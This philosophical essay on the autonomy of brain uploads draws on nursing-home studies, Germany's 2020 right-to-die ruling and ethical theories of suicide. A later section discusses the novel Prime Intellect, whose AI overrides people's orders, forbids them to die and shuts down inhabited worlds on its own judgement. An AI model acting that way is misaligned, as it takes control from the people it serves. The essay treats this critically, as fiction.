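I think the critics are right that a master who was certain to stay kind would do little harm to the slave's welfare, though he might still wrong the slave by keeping him enslaved. But that certainty matters much more in a long life than in a short one. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that an organisation running an upload turns cruel, goes bankrupt or falls into worse hands. Over forty years the chance is about 4%, which many people would accept. Over a thousand years it is about 63%. An upload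 who hopes to live for a very long time needs a degree of reliability that no human institution has shown, and the kindness of the present managers would not give her that.

Kramer's giant also lives in the hills and has walked away from his power, whereas the organisation would be running her street. Its power would be harder to ignore because it would use that power every day, even if gently.

### The man in the pit

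A person can also lack autonomy without a master. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Joseph Raz imagines a man who falls into a pit and stays there for the rest of his life. He has enough food and, once used to the place, doesn't suffer. He can hardly move, but he can decide whether to eat or sleep now or a little later, and whether to scratch his left ear.

The man makes choices all day, but Raz doesn't think he has an autonomous life, because none of his choices matters. An adequate range of options must include some with large and lasting consequences as well as trivial ones. The options must also differ from one another, so a hundred identical houses give a buyer less choice than one house and one flat. A controller who locks someone in therefore couldn't make up for it by offering more trivial choices, such as more kinds of ice cream.

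Raz pairs this case with that of a woman hunted by a fierce animal on a small desert island. Every decision she makes matters because a mistake could kill her, but she can think only about staying alive. Both people can reason well enough, and neither is subject to another person's will. They lack autonomy because their circumstances limit what they can choose.

The woman of forty would be in nearly the opposite position from the man in the pit. As an upload, she could take up astronomy, marry, or spend a century on one symphony, and these are as serious as most choices people make on Earth. She would lack only a few options, but they include leaving, dying and changing who is in charge. Raz would count that against her because he thinks autonomy requires independence as well as a range of options, and she would depend on the organisation even for the choices it left her. This distinction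 is also useful for judging care homes, because a home can give a resident more options by taking her out more often without changing who decides whether she goes.

### What happened when residents got some control

Pettit's and Raz's arguments don't depend on whether people are happier when they control their own lives. The question matters to a hedonist, because if losing control makes people miserable, a comfortable but controlled life is worse than it looks.

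In the best-known experiment on choice in care homes, Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin studied 91 residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home (*The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged*, 1976). The administrator told the 47 residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves and should decide how to arrange their rooms and spend their time. He let each of them choose a houseplant to look after and pick which of two nights to see a film. He told the 44 residents on the other floor that the staff were responsible for making them happy. They each got a plant too, but the nurses watered it, and the staff chose their film night.

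After three weeks, 48% of the residents with more responsibility said they felt happier, compared with 25% of the others. On the researchers' overall measure, 93% of the first group had improved, compared with 21% of the second.

Rodin and Langer went back after eighteen months and found that seven of the 47 residents given extra responsibility had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 in the second group (30%). They first reported the difference as clearly significant, and many textbooks have repeated that a houseplant halved the death rate. But they had made a statistical mistake, and in 1978 the journal published a correction stating that the difference was only marginally significant. If the extra responsibility had no effect on mortality, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in eleven.

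The study has another weakness, which the correction didn't address. Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors rather than individuals to the two treatments, so a particularly good nurse or a few sociable residents could account for some of the difference. The result suggests that small amounts of control can help, but it probably isn't a good measure of how much.

The administrator remained in charge on both floors and could have taken the plants away the next day. The residents who did better had control over a plant and a film night, which isn't much more than the man in the pit has over his meals. So if the experiment shows that control makes people happier, it also suggests that a controller can provide much of the benefit without giving up any power.

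A second experiment suggests that a home could make its residents happier without giving them more control. Richard Schulz (1976) divided forty residents of a retirement home into four groups of ten and arranged for students to visit three of the groups over two months. One group decided when the visits happened and how long they lasted. The second had no say but knew in advance when the student would come. The third got visits of similar number and length without warning, and the fourth got none. The first two groups ended up healthier and happier than the others, but the residents who controlled the visits did no better than those who could only predict them, perhaps because the benefit came from having something to look forward to.

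Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the study, when the students were no longer visiting. They reported in *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions* (1978) that the two groups that had benefited from the visits had declined sharply, while the other two had stayed about the same. Losing the company can't be the whole explanation, because the residents who got surprise visits lost it too and didn't decline. But each group started with only ten people, so a few illnesses could make a large difference.

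Schulz and Hanusa thought that their residents had come to rely on something outside themselves, whereas Langer and Rodin's had learned to see themselves as capable. If that is right, a controller that lets residents run part of their lives and later changes its mind may leave them worse off than if it had never done so. The finding matters for the woman of forty because she would arrive after decades of making her own decisions. Someone born in the organisation's world might not miss that freedom, having never had it.

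### Autonomy and happiness across countries

Later research has found the same link between autonomy and well-being in much larger samples. In *We Know This Much Is (Meta-Analytically) True*, Richard Ryan and colleagues (2022) reviewed sixty meta-analyses of self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and close relationships to thrive. They found broad support for the theory, and autonomy was consistently associated with well-being. Ryan is one of the theory's founders, so he isn't neutral, but the studies come from many research groups.

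In *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being* (2018), a meta-analysis of 36 samples with nearly 13,000 people, Shi Yu, Chantal Levesque-Bristol and Yukiko Maeda tested the common objection that autonomy is a Western taste. The correlation between autonomy and well-being averaged 0.46, which is large for this kind of research, and they found no significant difference between the United States and East Asia. In *What Is More Important for National Well-Being: Money or Autonomy?* (2011), Ronald Fischer and Diana Boer compared 63 countries using data on 420,599 people. They found that a society's individualism predicted low levels of anxiety, burnout and ill health more consistently than its wealth did.

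None of this proves that autonomy causes happiness. Cheerful people may feel freer, and individualist countries differ from others in many ways besides how much choice people have. The nursing-home studies are far smaller, but they are better evidence of causation because the researchers changed how much control residents had.

Another problem with using these findings against the gilded cage is that self-determination theory counts people as autonomous when they endorse what they do, even if someone else suggested it. A monk who gladly obeys his abbot can therefore score very high. The questionnaires measure something close to acting on one's own values, and are a much poorer measure of whether someone is in another's power. A happy upload who endorsed everything the organisation arranged for her might report more autonomy than an overworked single mother in a free country.

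In *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999), Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper gave word puzzles to children aged seven to nine. White American children worked hardest when they had chosen the puzzles themselves, while Asian American children worked hardest when they believed their mothers had chosen them. Both groups did worse when a stranger chose. It seems a choice made by someone you trust and feel close to can be as good as your own, or better.

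### What a utilitarian can do with this

A utilitarian who cares only about happiness has two reasons to give people control over their lives. The first is the direct effect on their mood and health. The second is Mill's point that people are usually the best judges of their own interests. Society has to go by general rules, which may be mistaken or may not fit a particular person.

Both reasons depend on facts that could be different. Suppose a decision is worth 10 units to a resident if it suits her and 2 if it doesn't. A busy official who barely knows her picks the suitable option half the time, which is worth 6 units on average. The resident herself picks it 70% of the time, which is worth 7.6, so she should decide even if she gets no satisfaction from it. But if a controller that has watched her for three centuries and can read her thoughts picks it 90% of the time, its decisions are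 worth 9.2. She should then decide for herself only if having the choice adds more than 1.6 units.

The controller might also supply that extra satisfaction. In experiments that David Glass and Jerome Singer described in *Urban Stress* (1972), people worked through bursts of very loud noise. Some had a button that they were told would stop it, but they were asked not to press it unless they had to, and hardly anyone did. Afterwards, the people with the button persisted longer at difficult puzzles than those without one, and made fewer mistakes in proofreading. They benefited from thinking that they could stop the noise, and the button would have helped them just as much if it hadn't been connected to anything. A purely hedonistic organisation could use the same method to make the woman feel in control without giving her any actual control.

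Mill had another argument that is harder to answer. He thought people develop judgement, foresight and self-control only by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. Someone whom others guided safely along a good path would never need these abilities, but Mill asks what she would be worth as a human being by comparison. If judgement is good in itself, a controller can't supply it by choosing well for her, but Mill has then moved some way from the view that only pleasure matters. If judgement is good only because it helps people live happily, a resident who will always have an excellent controller doesn't need much of it.

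The hedonist's best remaining reason to limit the controller's power is that the controller may be wrong or may stop caring, and nobody else would find out. The sum above depends entirely on the controller getting 90% of the decisions right, and the controlling organisation would be the only source for that figure. In September 2026 Judge Burrows ruled that a heavily supervised man of 25 had not lost his liberty under the new law, but he worried about who would now check on the man. According to Weightmans, the judge recalled that in the original Cheshire West case someone had changed the care records to play down concerns.

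## The German ruling of 2020: the right to choose one's death

On 26 February 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that anyone who can decide freely has a right to end their own life, whether or not they are ill.

The case was about section 217 of the criminal code. Suicide is not a crime in Germany, and until December 2015 neither was helping with one. Parliament then made it an offence to provide such help as a "professionalised service", meaning with the intention of doing it repeatedly. The maximum penalty was three years in prison. Relatives and close friends who helped in a single case stayed exempt. Parliament feared that open offers of help would make suicide look normal, and that old and ill people would feel expected to accept them. Seriously ill patients challenged the law, along with doctors, lawyers and associations that had helped people to die. Two of the complainants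 died before the judgment.

### How the court derived the right

The judgment, which is available in English as the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 26 February 2020* (2020), starts from two articles of the constitution. One makes human dignity inviolable and the other protects the free development of one's personality. German judges had long combined them into a general right of personality, which covers parts of a person's identity that the constitution doesn't list separately. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

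1. Respecting someone's dignity means treating her as a person who can decide for herself, and never as a mere object.
2. She must therefore be able to run her life on her own terms, and the state may not force her into a way of living that contradicts her idea of who she is.
3. No decision has more to do with who she is than the decision whether to go on living.
4. So the right of personality includes a right to end one's own life, and to accept help from anyone willing to give it.

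The judges refused to limit this right to people with an incurable illness or to any stage of life. If the state accepted only some reasons for dying, officials would be judging people's motives, and the judges thought that a free constitution leaves this to the person herself. She doesn't have to justify her decision to anyone. This is the most radical part of the ruling, but it's hard to avoid because the right is based on a person's authority over her own life, which healthy people have too, rather than on the relief of suffering.

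The judges also considered the objection that suicide destroys the basis of a person's dignity, because she can never decide anything again. They replied that a free decision to die is a last exercise of self-determination, and that dignity is the reason for letting people determine their own lives, not a limit on their doing so.

### Which protections the court allowed

The right covers only free decisions, and the court set four conditions for them. An acute mental disorder must not be shaping the person's will. She must know her alternatives and their consequences. She must be free from undue pressure, and her wish must be stable and have lasted for some time. Experts told the judges that around 90% of people who end their lives have a mental health condition, most often depression. They also said that 80% to 90% of people who survive an unplanned attempt later consider it a mistake.

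Given this evidence, the judges accepted that parliament may protect people from such decisions, even through criminal law. But they thought section 217 treated every wish to die as suspect and gave nobody a way to prove otherwise. A doctor could still legally help in a single case, but professional rules forbade it in much of Germany, so hardly any would. The judges also rejected the argument that patients could turn to better palliative care, which nobody has to accept, or go abroad. They held that people must be able to use the right in practice.

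Parliament may still require information and waiting periods, license organisations that offer help with suicide, ban especially dangerous forms of that help and punish those who break the rules. It may require more evidence of a lasting wish in some situations than in others. But it may not require a diagnosis of terminal illness, and nobody is obliged to help.

### German law since the ruling

Parliament has never passed such rules. It rejected two competing bills on 6 July 2023. One would have made assistance a crime again, with a few exceptions, as Mathias Stein's *FAQ Suizidhilfe* (2023) explains. Will, in *Viel Lärm um nichts* ("Much Ado About Nothing"), considered the failure of both bills the lesser evil for people who want to die. They can seek help without the restrictions in either bill.

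Assisting a suicide is therefore legal, but killing someone at her request remains a crime. The medical profession dropped the ban on doctors assisting suicide from its model code in 2021. According to Buschow's *Abgeordnete wollen neuen Vorschlag bis zum Sommer* ("Members want a new proposal by the summer"), one association alone reported nearly 900 assisted deaths in 2025. Deutschlandfunk's *Palliativstiftung beklagt mangelndes Wissen über Sterbebegleitung* (2026) put the total number of assisted suicides at about 1,000 a year, and the number of all suicides at ten times that.

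No statute sets out how to check that these decisions are free. In dpa-AFX's *Ärztepräsident begrüßt Neuanlauf zur Regelung der Sterbehilfe* (2025), the president of the German Medical Association described a man with treatable depression who had died with the help of an assisted-suicide association, and said it should never have happened. FAZ's *Wie Deutschland die Suizidhilfe regeln sollte* (2026), which proposes a new law, refers to early studies, individual cases and court judgments that point to failings in the advice people get and in the checks on whether they are deciding freely.

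In February 2026 a new cross-party group hoped to introduce a bill on assisted suicide by the summer. According to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Suizidpräventionsgesetz erneut auf dem Weg* (2026), the government restarted work in June on a separate suicide prevention law, whose predecessor had lapsed when the last parliament ended early. But Germany still had no statute on assistance on 23 October, when more than thirty medical societies published their own guidance. They recommend a waiting period and a check by two people, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Fachgesellschaften formulieren Leitlinien für Suizidassistenz* (2026). The court had said parliament could impose both safeguards.

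### Whether a life is one's own to end

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gives the best-known defence of a right like Germany's in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He distinguishes experiential interests, which concern how one's days feel, from critical interests, which concern whether one's life is a success by one's own standards. A woman who has always been independent may think that ten years of helpless dependence would spoil the life she has made, even if those years were painless. Dworkin holds that people have a right to shape their whole lives, including the end, by such convictions. In 1997 he and five other philosophers, including Nozick and John Rawls, asked the US Supreme Court to recognise this right for the terminally ill, but the justices unanimously declined.

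Dworkin applies his argument to Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. Suppose that, while she was well, Margo had asked doctors not to treat any other serious illness if she became demented. Dworkin thinks they should respect her wishes, even though she is now happy, because she expressed them when she could still judge her life as a whole. Rebecca Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, objects that doctors would be letting a contented patient die for the sake of values she no longer has.

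The woman of forty could leave similar instructions before her scan, asking for deletion if she ever stopped caring about anything outside the organisation's world. Unlike Margo, though, a healthy upload could presumably still judge her own life. If she wanted to go on living, Dworkin's argument would normally favour that wish over the old instructions. It would favour the instructions only if the organisation had altered her so much that she could no longer judge.

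People who reject utilitarianism don't have to accept a right to die. Immanuel Kant, who denied that morality is about producing happiness, thought suicide was wrong. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he imagines a man whose misfortunes have made him sick of life. If the man kills himself to escape, Kant says, he uses a person merely as a means to keeping his condition tolerable until the end. In Kant's view, things have a price and can be exchanged for something equally valuable, but persons have a dignity to which nothing is equivalent, including their own comfort.

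The German judges' phrase about not treating people as mere objects comes from Kant, yet they reached the opposite conclusion about suicide. They disagree with him about what autonomy is. The court considers a person autonomous if she decides by standards she has set for herself, whereas Kant thought she must follow a moral law that her own reason gives her, which is the same for everybody and may forbid what she most wants. Kant did leave some cases open. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he asks whether it was wrong for a man with rabies to kill himself to avoid harming others, rather than for his own comfort.

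David Velleman develops the Kantian view in *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999). He argues that what is good for a person matters only because the person matters, so it would be a mistake to destroy her for her own benefit. Others have to respect her dignity too, so she isn't entitled to give it up whenever she would be better off without it. Velleman makes an exception for people whose suffering or illness is already destroying them as rational beings, because death may then protect their dignity. He would allow a patient to die if pain had left her unable to think about anything else, but not if she had merely calculated that her remaining months would contain more bad than good.

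A critic can accept that persons have this special value and still deny that respecting it always means keeping them alive. We usually respect people by letting them make their own decisions, including bad ones. Velleman's argument also counts against entering the gilded cage. The woman would trade her standing as someone who governs her own life for a long and comfortable existence, which looks like the kind of exchange he rules out. A strict Kantian might tell her not to accept the offer and, if she accepted anyway, not to ask for deletion merely because she was unhappy.

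Utilitarian writers have often supported assisted dying. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Peter Singer argues that killing people is usually wrong because it deprives them of future happiness, frustrates their desires, overrides their choices and frightens everyone else. None of these reasons applies when a well-informed person with nothing good ahead of her asks to die, and nobody needs to fear a practice that requires their own request. In *The Morality and Rationality of Suicide* (1975), Richard Brandt advised that someone thinking of suicide should compare the futures open to her and remember that depression makes all of them look worse than they are. His advice supports waiting periods as well as a right to die.

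The German judges heard some evidence that the option can help people who never use it. One seriously ill complainant said an association's promise of help had made it easier for him to accept his illness and not to end his life at once. Psychiatrists confirmed that knowing about the option can keep some people from suicide. A utilitarian's support for a liberal law depends on effects like these. If the law led more people to die in a temporary crisis than it spared from misery, she would have to oppose it, while Dworkin would still think people with a considered wish to die had a right to help.

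### How the option could do harm

In an earlier article, *Against the Right to Die* (1992), Velleman argues that having the option to die can make a person worse off. Options do harm most clearly when others can exploit them. A night cashier who can open the safe is in more danger than one who can't. But an option can also do harm without any threats. If you haven't invited me to dinner, I can stay at home without offending you. Once you invite me, I have to come or decline, and I may have to give a reason.

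Most people never have to explain why they go on living. Velleman fears that a right to die would change this for people who are old, ill or expensive to look after. Their relatives might start to see their continued existence as a choice and ask for reasons. A grandmother might enjoy her life and still be unable to give reasons that satisfy her tired and impoverished children. Once she feels that she can't justify living, death might be better for her than the rest of her life, so she could choose it rationally, even though she would have been better off if nobody had given her the choice.

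The German judges accepted much of this. They said that parliament must counteract pressures that make people feel they have to explain why they are refusing help to die. Experts had told them that some elderly Dutch people had moved to care homes in Germany because homes in the Netherlands openly offered assisted dying. But there was no proof that such services put the old and ill under pressure, and the judges thought the risk justified regulation rather than a ban. Regulation can address only part of Velleman's worry, because a grandmother will still know that she has the right to choose death, and may still notice how tired her children look, even if the law stops doctors and care homes from raising the subject.

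### The reasons people gave in Oregon

Since 1997 Oregon has allowed doctors to help adults die if they are expected to live no more than six months. After each death the doctor fills in a form that lists seven concerns, and ticks any that contributed to the patient's request. The Oregon Health Authority summarised the forms for 2023 in *Oregon Death with Dignity Act* (2024). Doctors ticked loss of autonomy for 92% of the 367 people who died. They ticked being less able to do enjoyable things for 88%, loss of dignity for 64%, being a burden on others for 43%, and poor pain control, or concern about it, for about a third.

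These figures suggest that people who choose to die often want control more than relief from pain. That fits Dworkin's view better than it fits simple hedonism, but the evidence has limits. Most of the patients were in hospice care, so pain may have come low on the list because nurses were treating it well. The forms record what doctors believed, and they cover only patients who asked for help to die. Other dying patients may fear losing their autonomy just as much. The patients were also losing control mostly because their bodies were failing, so the figures are weak evidence of how people would feel about being under someone else's power.

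Above all, these people were already dying. They could choose between death now and death within months, so their decisions don't show that they valued autonomy more than a long life. A healthy person who chose to die at forty because she had lost control of her life would be much stronger evidence, but the Oregon data can't include anyone like her.

### Objections from disabled people

Many disability-rights campaigners object to assisted dying because of the reasons patients in Oregon most often give for choosing it. Not Dead Yet, an American group founded in 1996, points out that needing help to wash, dress or use the toilet is ordinary life for many disabled people. People try to talk a healthy man out of wanting to die, but they may find the same wish understandable in a disabled man and offer to help him die. Harriet McBryde Johnson, a lawyer who had a muscle-wasting disease, wrote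 about debating Peter Singer in *Unspeakable Conversations* (2003). She argued there that a choice to die isn't really free while people can't get the support they need to live well.

Outsiders do tend to misjudge disabled people's lives. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities for *The Disability Paradox* (1999), and 54% of those with serious and lasting disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. A newly disabled person may misjudge her own future in the same way, which is a good reason for a waiting period and for letting her meet people who have lived with the condition for years.

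Not all disabled people agree with the campaigners. Tom Shakespeare, a sociologist who has restricted growth, argues in *Disability Rights and Wrongs* (2006) that a movement that has fought for people's control over their lives should also support that control at the end of life. *Legal Physician-Assisted Dying in Oregon and the Netherlands* (Battin and colleagues, 2007) found little sign that assisted deaths are concentrated among vulnerable people. Rates were not raised among the elderly, the uninsured or people with physical disabilities, though the evidence on disability was mostly indirect. Death rates also can't show whether other people felt pressure and resisted it.

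The German approach avoids one part of the objection because it gives the right to everyone. A law that offers help to die only to the sick or disabled implies that their lives are less worth protecting than other people's. Canada has had this problem since 2021, when it extended assisted dying to people with serious illnesses or disabilities who aren't close to death. In 2025 a United Nations committee on disability rights asked Canada to reverse the change. But the German approach doesn't address Johnson's complaint, because a disabled woman may still find it easier to get help to die than to get a carer.

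### What changes for an upload

Transhumanists hope that technology will free people from the limits of human biology, including ageing, but they can still have reasons to want help to die. Nearly all of them believe in individual freedom over medical decisions, according to *Dying to live* (Buben, 2023). Some also plan to have their bodies or brains preserved in extreme cold until doctors can revive them, which is more likely to work if the brain isn't already damaged. In the early 1990s Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician with a brain tumour, asked Californian courts to let him be preserved before the tumour destroyed his brain. He saw this as a drastic treatment that was his only chance of staying alive, but the courts treated it as assisted suicide and turned him down.

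The scan that the woman of forty is considering could lead to the same dispute. It is a kind of treatment if the upload would be her, but it kills her if not. If judges decided that it kills her, even the broad German right might not help her, because the organisation's technicians would carry out the scan and could be guilty of killing her at her request.

Buben discusses someone very like her, a healthy 43-year-old with about forty years left, who is thinking of being preserved immediately. He too advises waiting, though he would reconsider if the technology looked much more likely to work. He doubts that worries about adjusting to a strange future should matter much, especially if suicide remains possible when the future turns out badly. The woman can't rely on that option, because the organisation would have to agree to her death.

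For a mortal, the right to die determines only when her life ends, but for an upload that doesn't age, it determines whether her life ends at all. Oregon's patients would have died within months even if the state had refused them, and a healthy German who can't get help to die will still die within decades. Kant could tell his unhappy man to endure his troubles until he died naturally, but the upload would have no natural death to wait for.

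Mistakes would therefore harm an upload more. She might suffer for as long as the organisation's computers ran if it wrongly refused her request, or lose thousands of good years if it granted a request she made in a passing crisis. Long waiting periods make more sense for her than for anyone alive today. Most of Oregon's patients would die before a year's wait ended, and it would take up a fortieth of the woman's remaining mortal life, but only a thousandth of an uploaded life of a thousand years. On the other hand, an upload with an open right to deletion might have to justify her existence for centuries to an organisation that could use her electricity for somebody else, whereas Velleman's grandmother has to do so only for her last few years.

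It would also be much harder to tell whether her decision met the German court's four conditions. The organisation could alter her mood, and she would depend on it for information about her alternatives. It could pressure her without anyone else knowing, and weaken or prolong her wish to die. Somebody independent would have to examine her, as the October guidance recommends for patients, but would also need to see the records of every change the organisation had made to her mind.

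The court's rule that nobody has to help would also cause a problem for uploads. It works tolerably well in Germany because a patient whose doctor refuses can look for another doctor or an association. An upload may have nobody to ask except the organisation that runs her. If it were as free to refuse as a doctor is, she would have a right in theory that she couldn't use, which the judges considered worthless. To make it usable, the law would have to require the organisation to delete her once her decision passed the checks, or give someone else the power to do so.

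## Prime Intellect and Permutation City: uploads who may not die

An upload who wants to die depends on whoever runs her, and two novels written in 1994 imagine a controller who refuses to allow it. In Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a machine keeps everybody alive because it may not let them come to harm. In Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), a man traps an upload of himself because he needs it for his research.

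### How a rule against harm abolishes death

Lawrence, the computer scientist in Roger Williams's novel, builds Prime Intellect to follow three laws from Isaac Asimov's robot stories. It may not harm a human being, or allow one to come to harm through inaction. It must obey people, unless they order it to harm someone. It must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the first two laws. Lawrence finds out how firmly the first law outranks the second after a gunman shoots at him in a television studio. He is willing to go back on stage and threatens to order the machine to appear with him. It can't obey, because somebody might shoot at him again.

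Prime Intellect then works out how to move and rearrange matter at any distance, and Lawrence hurriedly tries to add rules about consent. The machine accepts a rule against altering people without their permission, and another against reading their minds to predict what they will do. It rejects a third, against manipulating people's surroundings without their permission, because this conflicts with what the first law is already making it do for a patient in a nearby hospital. Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and has tumours in every organ, is dying there of a morphine overdose.

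Caroline cannot consent to treatment, but the machine treats her anyway. Under Williams's rules, altering someone without consent is less serious than causing a death, and presumably the machine also considers it less serious than letting someone die. It restarts Caroline's heart, removes the morphine one molecule at a time and takes out the tumours. She is still old, though, and the machine realises that old age will kill her and everyone else unless it intervenes.

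The words "through inaction" matter most here, because a machine that only had to avoid causing harm could have let Caroline die. Doctors also have a duty to rescue people, but a competent patient can refuse treatment. Lawrence's law has no such exception. A request to die is an order under the second law, so the first law always overrides it.

Nearly six centuries later, fourteen trillion people live in Cyberspace as information that Prime Intellect runs. It grants almost any wish that doesn't affect someone else against their will, so a resident can have a private planet or become a tiger. The closest residents can get to dying is a Death Contract, which some use for sport. Caroline, now 690, is their champion. She tells Prime Intellect to ignore her requests for a set period, such as twelve hours, while someone tries to kill her in an interesting way. At the moment of death, the first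 law overrides her instruction and Prime Intellect restores her to health.

According to Williams, Caroline once managed to die by infecting herself with rabies. She was dead for the 56 hours it took the machine to realise that it couldn't repair her nervous system and to restore her from an earlier state. The machine has since made sure that nobody can do this again.

Lawrence can watch the machine weigh such cases. It divides the impact of acting by the impact of not acting, and has to act if the result is below one. When Caroline changes her mind in the middle of a contract, the result for intervening is about 1.06, so the machine doesn't intervene. The result used to be 1.12, but it fell to 0.99 after an open-ended contract left Caroline's former nurse doing nothing but stimulating the pleasure centres of her own brain. Adding time limits brought it back above one. A resident can therefore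 bind herself to twelve hours of agony, but she can't choose to stop existing afterwards.

### Caroline's complaint

Williams advertises the novel by listing what the best possible future will lack, such as war, sickness and fear, and adds that there will be "nothing to do". Caroline tells Prime Intellect that a human being needs "something to fight, to resist, to work for". She lives in an empty white space and lets her body age naturally for decades at a time. Her tattoos, which a friend cut into her skin with an obsidian knife, are among the few things she has that Prime Intellect didn't give her.

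She competes fiercely to remain champion, so she isn't listless like Elina Makropulos. But nothing she does affects whether she or anyone else will be alive and well tomorrow.

She is right about some activities, since nobody in Cyberspace needs a farmer or a nurse. But she is wrong about others, such as trying to win back an old friend, which the machine can't do for a resident because the friend has to agree. Nedic (2014), in *Review of Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, calls the novel philosophically simplistic and prefers Egan's fiction, where people find reasons to live without death. The criticism seems fair, because most residents we meet spend their time on sex and violence, and hardly anybody has a project that takes a century.

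Caroline eventually brings the machine down with an argument about the residents who, like her former nurse, do nothing but stimulate their brains.

1. These people are no longer human, so they are as good as dead.
2. More people join them as time passes, and nobody comes back.
3. Given endless time, everyone will join them.
4. So the machine will have caused more deaths than it prevented.

As she talks, the figure for undoing the machine's takeover of the world falls from 4.6 to about 1.1. Lawrence says he agrees with her, then orders the machine to stimulate his brain. The figure drops to 0.999 and Cyberspace collapses.

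A hedonist would reject the first step, since nobody in Cyberspace is enjoying themselves more than these people. The third step isn't certain either. If one resident in 10,000 took up brain stimulation each year, half would have done so after about 6,900 years, and nearly everyone would eventually. But if the yearly risk halved every century, as people learned from the example of others, only about 2% ever would.

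Even a sound version of the argument would be a poor reason to risk fourteen trillion lives, when many residents like the machine enough to worship it. Caroline's unhappiness justified letting her leave. She might have attacked the machine even if it had let her go, because it had also shut down four hundred inhabited worlds that it saw as a threat to humans. But a controller that won't let unhappy residents leave gives them a motive to destroy the place for everyone.

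In a later essay, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Roger Williams argues that happiness is a state but life is a process. People enjoy solving a puzzle because solving it changes them. He had sat in casinos with card counters so skilled that winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour bored them. They had found winning their first million an adventure, but the second was a grind. He thinks immortals would have to keep growing to stay happy and would eventually run out of room, so they would have to shrink now and then, by gradually forgetting or by going back to an earlier state. He admits that any method that worked would be unpleasant for them.

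How soon they run out of room depends on how they grow. A mind that grew by 1% a year would be about 21,000 times its original size after a thousand years. But someone who learned a poem a week would know 52,000 poems by then, which a computer could store easily, so the woman of forty might go for thousands of years without needing to forget anything.

Forgetting would also make it harder for her to be allowed to die. The German court protects a wish to die only if it has lasted for some time. Suppose the organisation required the wish to last a year but reset her memory every eleven months. She could come to want death in every eleven-month period for centuries and never qualify.

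### A Copy without a way out

*Permutation City* begins in June 2045. Paul Durham wakes in a sunny bedroom, remembers lying on a trolley while technicians prepared to scan his brain, and realises he is the Copy, Egan's word for an upload. The original Durham is alive and well outside. He has already made four Copies, and each shut itself down within fifteen minutes of waking. The fifth decides to do the same. He finds the shutdown menu, straps on a virtual parachute and pulls the release lever, which comes off in his hand. Inside the pack is a note from the original, who writes that he couldn't afford another scan and has had somebody disable the shutdown option.

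In *Permutation City*, about 98% of Copies are made from people who were very old or dying, and 15% of those Copies decide, usually within hours, that they can't face living this way. Every Copy of a young and healthy person has shut itself down. Egan invented these numbers, so they aren't evidence about real uploads, but the difference between the groups is believable. A dying man's Copy has to choose between this life and none, while a healthy man's Copy knows that somebody with his memories will go on living, so he loses little more than the few minutes since he woke. Durham's Copy compares this loss to forgetting a dream.

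The forty-year-old woman is healthy, like the people whose Copies all leave. But the scan would destroy her body, so her upload would have as much to lose as a dying man's.

With no way out, Durham's Copy takes a long shower, eats breakfast, walks in the virtual sunshine and begins to enjoy himself. Soon he is unsure whether he wants to die. Perhaps the other four Copies left too early. But he may be warming to this life only because he can have no other, which would make his wish to stay an adaptive preference. He decides that the choice can be his own only if the original treats him as a partner. The original agrees so quickly that the Copy starts having second thoughts.

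### Whether an original may bind his Copy

Durham could say that he is only holding himself to his own decision. The Copy remembers wanting this experiment and choosing it freely, knowing the drawbacks. People often arrange things so that they can't back out later, and we usually admire them for it.

But the original disabled the exit after the scan. The Copy remembers agreeing to wake up with a way out, and he is sure he would never have agreed otherwise. When the original changed the terms, he knew that nothing he did to the Copy could happen to himself. Farnell (2000) observes in *Attempting Immortality* that a Copy starts to develop separately as soon as it is conscious, so the two soon become different people. The Copy thinks the original would never have treated anybody else this way, and could do it only because he still thought of the Copy as himself.

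Their shared past can't give the original this authority. Both remember the decision, so if that memory entitled the original to lock the Copy in, it would also entitle the Copy to lock the original in his study until he had finished the research, which nobody would accept. The original can confine the Copy, and not the other way round, only because he controls the software.

It would be harder to object if Durham had removed the exit before the scan, because both futures would then have been ahead of him. On Parfit's view, he would have had as much reason to care about the Copy as about the man who walked out of the clinic. He would have been more like Ulysses, who ordered the ropes and then suffered in them himself. But the Copy recalls that, while preparing for the scan, he kept up his courage by thinking about the man who would stay outside, and someone who always pictures one of his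 two futures can easily accept terrible terms for the other.

A temporary rule would be easier to defend. Durham expected his Copy to panic. If he had decided before the scan to disable the exit for one day, he would have protected the Copy from a choice made in shock and then let the Copy decide. Prime Intellect's time limits are a similar compromise. The case for a rule gets weaker the longer it lasts, because after a day the Copy has experience of being a Copy that the original will never have.

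The woman of forty can't take comfort in the thought that another version of her will stay outside, so she has good reason to carefully read the clause about leaving. If the organisation used a scan that left her alive, it shouldn't take orders from the original woman about the upload's exit.

Copies in Permutation City have no legal right to insist on being shut down. The law requires every Copy to have a shutdown option, but only because of a technical standard for software. The original, the man the Copy was made from, easily broke that standard and also cut the Copy's line to the outside world, so the Copy can't complain to anyone. The Copy thinks about slitting his wrists, but expects that the original would let him die and then run him again from the start without the knife. The original has already rerun the first four Copies hundreds of times, changing details of their surroundings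 and hoping to find something that would stop them wanting to leave.

An upload's right to leave would therefore have to include a way to contact somebody outside and a ban on restarting her. She would also need protection against being shut down against her will, which may happen to a Copy who runs out of money. Farnell points out that Copies exist only while somebody pays for the computing, and the poorer ones have to run even more slowly than the rest.

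### What an exit is worth

A utilitarian can leave aside the question of authority and ask whether uploads' lives go better with an exit. Suppose that without an exit every upload lives for a thousand years, and that an upload with a good life gains 5 units of welfare a year while one with a bad life loses 60. Assume also that if there is an exit, uploads with bad lives leave after one year and nobody else leaves.

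| Chance of a bad life | Expected value with no exit | Expected value with an exit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1,500 | 4,494 |
| 1% | 4,350 | 4,949 |

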